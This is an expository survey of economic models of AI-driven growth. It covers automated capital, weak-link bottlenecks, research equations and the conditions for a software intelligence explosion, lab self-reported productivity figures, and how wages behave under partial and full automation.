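The models represent physical build times by the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) starts its simulations of the American economy with capital worth 2.5 times a year's output, so each unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year. With 20% of output saved and 5% of capital wearing out each year, capital grows by only 3% a year.

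Automation does not raise that figure at first if robots are only just worth building, because such robots add no more output than the equipment the firm could have bought for the same money. For the capital stock to grow by 20% a year, each unit of capital would have to produce about 1.25 units of output, roughly three times as much as now.

The land model's long-run growth rate of 20% could therefore take a very long time to appear. If the economy starts with today's ratio of capital to output, the same rates of saving and wear, and 1% technology growth, output grows by a little under 4% a year at first. Growth reaches about 7% after 50 years and 11% after a century. If automation instead triples the output from each unit of capital at the start, growth begins at about 19%.

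The incentive to invent machines that reproduce faster would push the economy towards the quicker path. These models leave open the engineering question of how far inventors could get. Machines could do all the work whether a factory takes a month or ten years to copy itself, but the two cases lead to very different forecasts for the next few decades.

### Goods that still need people

Some goods may require human workers no matter how capable machines become. For instance, parents may insist on a human carer for their children, and sports fans may want to watch human players. These preferences do not prevent machines from building more machines, so Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can make all capital goods but not all consumption goods.

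The machine stock then grows at a rate of sA − d, as before. People use some of the machines to make more machines and the rest, together with workers, to make consumption goods. What happens to consumption depends on how well machines can replace workers there:

- If machines and workers are gross substitutes in making consumption goods, consumption grows rapidly and the labour share falls to zero.
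- If they are gross complements, consumption soon runs into the shortage of workers. Machines keep multiplying but do consumers little good.
- If the elasticity is exactly one, consumption grows rapidly and the labour share stays constant.

With an elasticity of one and a capital share of one third in consumption goods, a machine stock that grows by 30% a year raises consumption by 10% a year. Workers keep two thirds of consumption spending, which makes this case the exception to the rule that machine-driven growth eliminates the labour share.

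Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one. A large labour share doesn't require that exact value, since workers also keep a large share when machines are gross complements to labour. But a constant labour share is unlikely to coincide with permanently fast growth in consumption. An elasticity slightly below one could still produce something similar for a long time before the shortage of workers slowed consumption growth.

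Manufacturing has become more dependent on machines in recent decades, while demand for service workers has stayed high. This loosely fits the exception. But Trammell and Korinek report that ongoing work on the supply chains for robots and computer equipment has found little evidence of a growth explosion starting in capital goods.

Goods that need people also complicate the measurement of growth. GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose people spend 10% of their money on machine-made goods whose quantity grows by 50% a year, and 90% on human services that don't grow. GDP then grows by 5%. If machine-made goods later grow by 100% a year but become so cheap that they take only 2% of spending, GDP growth falls to 2%. Trammell (2025) argues more generally, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*,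 that GDP growth can slow even when an economy's productive capacity speeds up greatly. Forecasters who expect an explosion in what machines can make should therefore not assume that it will appear in GDP.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed case for a slow acceleration. They call tasks "weak links" because, when tasks are complements, the scarcest one limits total output. They use the same task model that implies the cap on output, but fit it to American data with an elasticity of 0.3.

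They chose such a low figure for two reasons. First, the estimates they cite for the elasticity between capital and labour mostly range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because firms can also replace workers by automating more tasks. Second, a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computers were gross substitutes for other inputs, that share should have risen as computers became cheaper.

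Jones and Tonetti show how strong the effect is by supposing that AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 1%. Cognitive work might account for a third of GDP, and infinite productivity there would raise output by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain from cognitive work would be 50%, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

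The calculation for cognitive work leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If they doubled the workforce in the remaining human jobs and did the work as well as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of nearly 50% at an elasticity of 0.3. Some would do the new work less well, so the realistic figure is lower, but assuming that they all stay idle is too pessimistic.

The full simulations let firms automate a task whenever machines become cheaper than workers, both in making goods and in research. In the first version, machines improve as fast as the whole American private business sector has since 1950. Growth rises from about 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

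In the second version, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the usual rate in rich countries.

These results depend on automation estimates generated by AI. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. The estimated automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. From this they infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs. If the true pace of automation was half the estimated pace, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points, which would remove most of the evidence for the central mechanism.

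Jones and Tonetti also calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would have been lost if machines had kept improving but never taken over another task. In a talk six weeks before that draft, they attributed around half of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The two figures may be based on different definitions of automation's contribution, and they warn that their numbers are preliminary.

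An essential process that is hard to improve can be a weak link that holds back even an economy that needs no workers. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speed has risen about 100-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains.

Critics of the slow forecasts mostly dispute how soon the weak links will disappear. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give to such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones. The blogger expects automation much earlier than Jones does.

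As machine-made output becomes cheap, the remaining human tasks take most of the income, so anyone who automates one of these weak links can earn a great deal. Critics could point to this incentive, but Jones and Tonetti already let firms respond to it, and growth is still slow in their first version. To overturn that result, critics need evidence that AI will improve at the remaining tasks much faster than machines did in the past. An AI that could do every cognitive task would meet that condition for office work, but we still wouldn't know how quickly robots could do the rest.

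Jones and Tonetti agree with Trammell and Korinek that growth explodes once machines can do everything. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains arrive late because machines must first take over the vast majority of the weak links. In the version based on private business, an economy that eventually automates everything follows almost the same path for 75 years as one that never automates the last 3% of tasks.

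## Predict growth when machines do the research

In the models of automated production, AI multiplies the machines while technology improves at its usual pace. In the opposite case, machines do the research and people still run the hospitals, farms and building sites, so AI affects growth only by changing how fast technology improves. Trammell and Korinek think this case is more likely than automated production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to cause an extreme growth explosion. The outcome depends mostly on one ratio.

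### The research equation

Most work on the question starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × L^λ

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve. λ measures how well people can do research in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

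Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. It comes from research inside the economy, but it cannot continue at a steady rate unless research effort keeps growing. Each year, the rise in A pulls the growth rate down by β times the growth of A, and the rise in L pushes it up by λ times the growth of L. The two cancel out when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L

λ/β is the ratio that Bloom and colleagues put at about one third. If the population grows by 1% a year, and the number of researchers with it, technology improves by 0.33% a year. Rich countries have done much better than that, partly because a growing share of their people went into research. At a ratio of one third, growth of 2% a year takes 6% more research effort every year, which no country can keep up forever with people alone.

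### Replacing the researchers

Suppose machines now do all the research, while production still needs people as much as before. Output is then roughly proportional to A × L, where L is the workforce. The stock of machines grows in line with output, so if research gets a constant share of the machines, research effort is proportional to A × L too. Putting this in place of the number of researchers gives

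growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β) × L^λ

Better technology makes the economy richer, and a richer economy has more machines to do research. This partly offsets new ideas getting harder to find. Steady growth is now λ/(β − λ) times population growth, as long as λ is smaller than β. The table shows the results for a population that grows by 1% a year.

| λ/β | Steady growth with human researchers | Steady growth with machine researchers |
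|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (Bloom and colleagues) | 0.33% | 0.5% |
| 3/5 (Ekerdt and Wu) | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 5 (computer chips) | 5% | None: growth is hyperbolic |

Automating all the world's research adds less than a fifth of a percentage point to long-run growth if the ratio is one third. When the ratio is close to one, a small error in estimating it changes the forecast completely.

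The long-run figures also leave out a temporary surge in growth. Suppose the machinery devoted to research rises a hundredfold relative to the size of the economy and then stays at that level. With a ratio of one third, technology ends up ten times as advanced as it otherwise would. How fast it gets there depends on λ itself, not only on the ratio. If λ is 1, growth jumps from 0.33% to 33% a year and drops below 5% within ten years. If λ is 0.5, growth jumps only to 3.3% and then fades slowly.

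A hundredfold increase is more plausible than it sounds. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years. No existing software is that capable and efficient, and estimates of the brain's computing power are rough.

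Trammell and Korinek add that the surge may never end, because faster research would lead sooner to machines that can take over production. The 0.5% forecast therefore applies only while automation is limited to research. That limit seems unlikely to hold for long in an economy with ten million tireless engineers.

### Chips, software and a ratio above one

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought gives a simple version of the test, which counts how many times a technology's performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If performance doubles exactly once, automated research produces exponential growth at a constant rate. If it doubles more than once, each doubling comes sooner than the one before.

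In the equation for machine researchers, growth is hyperbolic when λ exceeds β. This is the Type II explosion of Aghion and colleagues, with λ − β in place of their φ. With a constant population, the formula goes to infinity after 1/[(λ − β) × g] years, where g is the growth rate at the start. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, an economy that starts at 2% a year reaches that point in about 62 years. If an initial surge lifts the starting rate to 20%, it takes about six years. The date therefore depends on the starting growth rate as well as on λ and β.

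The ratio of 5 for chips compares two growth rates. Chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months, while the industry's research workforce has grown one fifth as fast, doubling every seven and a half years. But if the total effort behind better chips, including work in other industries, grew five times as fast as the industry's own workforce, the true ratio is only 1. Research also needs more than chips, so even a high ratio for chips would not be enough to predict growth in the whole economy.

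Software matters more to the debate because better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, who can then improve the software again. If this loop is strong enough, it could cause an intelligence explosion without any new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares the pace of software progress with growth in the number of human researchers in the field, and concludes that software has probably improved faster. On that basis, the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months. According to Trammell and Korinek, the software progress behind this estimate has roughly halved the computation needed for many AI capabilities each year.

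The comparison leaves out the researchers' computers. AI companies have bought chips at least as fast as they have hired people, and the extra experiments may explain part of the progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) include both. They assume that staff, computing power for experiments and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is 1. If they had counted only staff, and staff had doubled each year, the ratio would have been 1.6. The evidence for a software-only explosion therefore depends heavily on how much of the progress is attributed to computing power.

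The ratio of λ to β may also be different for machines than for people. Human researchers are separate brains that exchange ideas slowly, while a company can combine its chips into one large, well-connected system, which might raise λ. Some discoveries come from combining many existing ideas, and a large AI model could consider bigger combinations than a person can, which might lower β. Both changes would make an explosion more likely, but nobody has measured either.

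### When machines also do part of the production

So far production has depended on people. Trammell and Korinek also derive the condition for an explosion when machines do part of both jobs:

Y = A × K^α

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × K^ξ

Here α is capital's share of income from production, and ξ measures how strongly extra machines speed up research. The population is constant, so labour drops out. If the stock of machines grows in line with output, K is proportional to A × K^α, and therefore to A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the research equation gives

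growth rate of A = c × A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β.

When machines do all the research, ξ equals λ, and the condition becomes λ/β > 1 − α. If the estimates carry over to this version of the model, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of one third requires a capital share above two thirds, about twice the present level. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of three fifths requires a share above only 40%, slightly more than today's.

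If machines do all the production and land takes 5% of income, α is 0.95. Even with a ratio of one third, an explosion then requires machines to account for only 15% of the weight in research. Partial automation of both production and research can therefore cause an explosion even when complete automation of research alone cannot.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in the others more productive. Suppose artificial researchers do all the work on both software and chips, and better technology in either field allows more of them to run. If the ratio is 0.6 in each field, neither could produce explosive growth alone, but the two together do, because in this simple case only the sum of the ratios, 1.2, has to exceed one.

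Their model has a second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simulation that follows recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. This suggests that automating AI research is nearly enough to produce this result, if the trends continue and other sectors automate a little. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This condition matters a lot, because the slow and fast simulations of Jones and Tonetti differ mainly in how quickly machines improve at the tasks.

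### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop in AI research is already strong enough to keep research accelerating. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues even if the number of researchers and the stock of chips stop growing. This is a weaker condition than an explosion because the acceleration can later fade.

Their method is to follow the loop one step at a time and multiply the effects. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms make AI more capable. If the product of the three effects is greater than one, progress speeds up. In their notation:

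(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is λ/β, which they set at 1. For the third effect, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. To keep the pace of progress from falling, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must add about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

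The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

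The result is much less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of that rate run from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The table repeats the calculation for five of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | λ/β | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
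|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, the reported 9% would already be enough. In a research note, METR (2026), the AI-testing organisation where Cunningham works, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and says a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. That is a fair reading of the numbers, which also cannot rule out that an acceleration has begun.

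A separate calculation gives more support to the sceptical answer. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the gain in research effort per index point should equal the share of its research budget a company spends on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. A 15% gain per point would then require spending at least half the budget on running AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The factor comes from two studies of older models, so this estimate is also rough.

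### The laboratories' own measurements

The best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which reports on that post, Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code.

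Other figures from 2026 also show a steep rise:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Models released in 2025 had managed 50%.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.
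- The median OpenAI researcher's spending on AI went from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced.

All of these are self-reported, and none measures how much faster AI is improving. Lines of code are a poor measure of research because a program can be longer without being better. A company can also choose which decisions to include in a comparison. The spending figures are more convincing, since $600 a day comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days, and a company has little reason to waste that much. But spending is an input to research and only weak evidence of what the research achieves.

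Outside evidence suggests smaller gains. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4- to 2-fold. A 2025 study by Becker and colleagues found that AI made experienced open-source programmers less productive, though the tools have improved a lot since. A twofold gain over the 16 index points would be only about 4% per point, below every threshold in the table.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that AI will automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. The difference matters because if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, and the steps must be done in sequence, research can go at most ten times as fast, however good the AI is at the rest.

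### What might slow or stop the acceleration

Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any hyperbolic growth curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. But they point out that the automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows when growth will start to slow.

**Experiments and computing power.** Artificial researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Suppose computing power for experiments is fixed, and researchers and computing power have equal weight in research. If a company then multiplies its artificial researchers by 100, research effort rises 30-fold when the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 2, and 10-fold when it is 1. When it is 0.5, research effort only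 doubles, and adding more researchers cannot raise it further.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. One reply is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, which works if small experiments are informative enough. Measured progress has been faster on the largest models, and this is a reason to doubt that they are, because improvements that matter at that scale may have to be tested there.

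Companies can also buy more chips, and AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. But most of their spending depends on outside investors, who may lose patience. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

**Learning from the real world.** Trammell and Korinek raise the possibility that research needs information that only ordinary economic activity generates. For example, engineers learn from machines that break in customers' factories, and adding a million simulated engineers would not make those failures happen sooner. If so, research effort depends on economic output rather than the number of artificial researchers. The equation for the whole economy, with its ratio of perhaps one third, then applies, and a software-only explosion becomes much less likely.

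Language models fit this objection quite well, since they improved greatly when companies learned to use the vast amount of text on the internet. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design the practice environments in which later models learn. That should work well in programming, where a computer can check the answer at once, but it is less promising in medicine, where a researcher may wait years to find out whether a treatment worked.

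**Some work must happen in sequence, whether people or machines do it.** If each experiment takes a month, builds on the previous one and improves the technology by 1%, the technology can't improve by more than 12.7% a year. More researchers can help choose the next experiment, but they can't run it before the last one has finished. Automation therefore raises growth only until it reaches that limit.

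The ceiling may rise if better technology shortens each experiment. This is plausible for computations, but much less so for clinical trials. Trammell and Korinek think we can only speculate today about whether the ceiling would rise fast enough for an explosion.

In a model by Aghion and colleagues, AI that speeds up only part of the work of innovation can slow growth, because inventions may lose their value before they pay for themselves. Suppose an invention costs $10 million and earns $2 million a year until a rival copies or overtakes it. It has to stay ahead for five years to pay for itself. If automated research helps rivals overtake it in two years, nobody will fund it.

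Complete automation weakens the objection, because an invention that costs only $3 million is still worth making if it stays ahead for two years. It doesn't remove the objection, because many models of this kind already treat capital as the only input to research, and growth still does not explode in them. However, governments can pay for research that no company would find profitable, and investors have so far been willing to finance AI companies well ahead of their revenue.

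**Progress in only some algorithms.** If training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one, a hundredfold improvement in that one cuts the total cost by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

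To speed up its own development, AI needs to be good at improving algorithms, but economic output requires a much broader range of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate than broad ones, because a computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm works. They suggest that mathematics, software and parts of chemistry might advance rapidly while messier fields lag behind. A narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, and the gains could then spread quickly to other work. Without such a discovery, AI research could accelerate for years before national output did.

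## Predict wages under partial and full automation

Even if output were certain to grow by 20% a year, wages could rise or fall, because the average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If that share falls from 60% to 6%, output per worker has to grow tenfold before wages return to their starting level. That takes about 13 years at 20% growth and 116 years at 2%. In most models of full automation, output grows without limit while the labour share shrinks towards zero, so wages depend on which changes faster.

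In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. When the share is above that level, automation that lowers it raises wages, because output grows by more than enough to offset workers' smaller share. They estimate that the share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve rich countries they examined, and that the fall in the American share accounts for 16% of the country's wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

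The proof is sound, but the estimate is fragile because their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars. Writing 200 dollars as 0.2 thousand dollars reverses the result, even with the same elasticity, because the logarithm of 200 is positive and the logarithm of 0.2 is negative. They also assume that technology causes the fall in the labor share. If firms with market power cause it, they expect wages to fall too.

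### Tasks in order of difficulty

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes how wages could rise for years and then collapse. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task people can do, including physical work.

They divide jobs into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures needs almost none, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal, although people find it easy. At any date, machines can do the tasks below a certain threshold, and only people can do the tasks above it. The threshold rises as computing power grows. In this account, new occupations only recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, writes, reads and judges, all tasks people did long before chatbots existed.

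The tasks combine as in the task model behind the growth forecasts, and in any task below the threshold one unit of capital does the work of one worker. If machines can do a share Φ of the tasks, labour is scarce as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

When there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one, workers do only the tasks machines can't do, and a worker earns more than a unit of capital.

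When the inequality fails, some people work on the same tasks as machines, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. Competition then lowers everyone's wage to that level, including the wages of people whose own tasks no machine can do.

The table uses Korinek and Suh's starting values, with 4.6 units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. It holds capital fixed.

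| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 96% |
| 50% | 1.64 | 1.35 | 82% |
| 60% | 2.10 | 1.41 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

At first, automation lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, and each worker produces more. Later, too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and wages fall. The wage peaks when machines can do about 58% of the tasks. Korinek and Suh start their simulations at 61%, where the wage is 1.40, so without new capital, wages would fall from the first year. Once machines can do 82% of the tasks, wages would have fallen by 64%, although people would still do almost a fifth of the tasks on their own.

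The fall can also be sudden. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of the tasks. Once machines can do about 83%, total wages drop by roughly 85%. A forecaster who extrapolated from wages just before the drop would have predicted that they would keep rising.

### The race between automation and capital

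The table leaves out the new machines that people would build as capital became more profitable. More capital makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

Suppose the list of tasks has no end, and machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the capital stock can grow by at most 18% a year in the long run. Their formulas then give these results:

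| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| More than 18% | None, after a fall to 0.50 |

Up to 9%, faster automation means faster wage growth, because there is plenty of capital to put to work on the new tasks. Above 9%, capital can't keep up. Wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so the labour share heads towards zero. (Korinek and Suh's proposition states that it approaches one in this range, which must be a slip, since wages can't grow at 12% and output at 18% while the workers' share rises.)

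The percentage depends on how many hard tasks there are, or how thick the tail of the distribution is. If the tail is thick enough that each doubling of computing power brings another 7% of the remaining tasks within reach, wages grow by about 14% a year with one doubling a year. If the tail is so thin that each doubling brings half of the remaining tasks within reach, wages collapse. Faster growth in computing power has the same effect as a thinner tail, which is why Korinek and Suh state the condition in their working paper's abstract as automation proceeding slowly enough.

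The tail of hard tasks may also end, because a human brain has finite computing power and so there may be a hardest task that people can do. Once machines can do that task, wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work, however much people save.

The 18% limit requires people to save 56% of output, so it should not be read as a forecast. They save that much in the model because capital earns 50% a year before depreciation. If they saved 30%, capital would grow by only 5% a year in the long run, and any automation faster than that would make wages collapse.

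### Four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. Two use dates from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Endless tail; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
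| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Early burst | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but an endless tail remains | Grows in line with wages after the recovery | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

For several years, workers in the last scenario fare much as they do in the five-year scenario. Then the capital stock catches up, labour becomes scarce again and pay starts to grow. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that human work had permanently lost its value. That would depend on which tasks machines still couldn't do, and wage statistics don't record those.

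In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave each of the first three scenarios a probability above 10%. That judgement is defensible, but it leaves open almost the whole range from steady wage growth to a collapse within five years.

The size of the collapse is uncertain. Trammell and Korinek accept that wages rise at first, but point out that we can't determine from today's data where they would settle. Economists can't observe workers' productivity separately from the weight of their work in output, so two versions of the model can fit the present equally well but predict different wages after full automation. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the weight and adjusting productivity to fit the same data quadruples the final wage. Applied to Korinek and Suh's figures, that would turn the fall from 1.40 to 0.50 into a rise to 2.00.

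### Better technology for workers or for machines

The four scenarios also keep general technology fixed. If machines take over research as well, the wage floor begins to rise. At 10% technology growth a year, a wage of 0.50 would return to 1.40 after about 11 years. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, wage growth keeps accelerating, and both output and wages become infinite shortly after year 10.

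This rescue works only if new technology makes people more productive as well as machines. Trammell and Korinek examine what happens if it improves only machines. In the CES form, with no land, the wage is proportional to output raised to the power 1 − ρ. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, ρ is 0.5, and a 16-fold rise in output makes wages four times as high. If the elasticity is 10, ρ is 0.9, and the same growth raises wages by only 32%. With perfect substitutes, ρ is 1, and wages stay flat unless technology also makes workers more productive.

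One argument that robots can't lower total wages is based on a comparison with immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as natives, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough capital for everyone. If their skills differ, natives as a group gain from trading with them, although natives who do the same work as the immigrants may lose.

The comparison no longer holds when capital can be used either as robots or as tools for people. As robots improve, owners move capital from tools to robots, leaving the remaining workers with fewer tools. When tools earn a third of the income in the sector that employs people, wages rise only if technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as robots do. If robots improve by 10% a year and worker technology by 2%, wages fall by about 3% a year.

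This seems to be the most important disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic wage models, and past data can't settle it. The answer depends on how strongly inventors respond to the incentive to improve machines instead of workers.

### Competition for land

Land makes matters worse for workers because machines need it too. When Trammell and Korinek add a fixed factor and assume that technology improves only the machines, the wage becomes proportional to

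Y^(1 − ρ/ᾱ)

Here ᾱ is the share of income that goes to everything except land. Wages rise with output only if ᾱ is greater than ρ.

With a land share of 5%, ᾱ is 0.95. If ρ is 0.9, which means an elasticity of 10, the exponent is about 0.053, so a hundredfold increase in output raises wages by 27%. If machines are perfect substitutes and ρ is one, the exponent is about −0.053, and the same increase in output lowers wages by 22%. Wages rise with output only if the elasticity is below 20. Nobody could measure whether the elasticity was 10, 20 or infinite before such machines existed, so we can't use this model to predict even whether wages would rise or fall. In both cases, wages change much less than output.

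Korinek and Suh get a harsher result when they give the fixed factor 10% of income and keep the endless tail of the business-as-usual scenario, in which wages would otherwise grow forever. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. As returns to capital diminish, people stop adding to it, and the wage falls towards 0.14. But this version has no technical progress apart from automation, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

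### Paying people what it would cost to replace them

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that workers as a group can't end up worse off. He counts robots and energy as part of computing power, and assumes that some finite amount of it can do any kind of work, including physical work, and that its supply grows without limit.

He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy needs more and more bottleneck work to keep growing, but it can grow with a fixed amount of supplementary work. Machines therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

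A person in bottleneck work then earns the cost of the computing power she saves. If replacing an accountant would take ten chips at $1 an hour each, she earns $10 an hour, even if she earned $40 when nothing could replace her. People in supplementary work earn less than their replacement would cost, because otherwise firms would automate their jobs too. Wages therefore stop rising with output, and labour's share of income falls to zero.

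That last change could be slow. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 calculations per second for all the world's computers and 10^15 or more for one human brain. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times as much computing power as all the computers. If the number of chips kept doubling every ten months, closing that gap would take about eleven years, or much longer if the brain's computing power is closer to the higher estimates.

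Restrepo proves that total wages don't fall by imagining that a representative 1% of the workforce lives without AI and produces things exactly as people did before. They would produce 1% of the old output. If these same workers earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them out of it would raise total output. This is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so total wages must be at least as high as before AGI.

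In Restrepo's comparison, "before" means an economy in which people work with no computing power and no other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker earns 0.50 without machines and 0.50 after full automation. The two results can both be true because full automation leaves wages no lower than in an economy without machines, but 64% lower than in one where machines already support people's work, as they do today.

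Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a related criticism in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" when the starting point is today's partly automated economy, and cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job. The proof also fails if the economy needs some other scarce resource, because the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and minerals. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources and that wages and land rents combined would still not fall. Wages alone could still fall, which would hurt workers who own no land.

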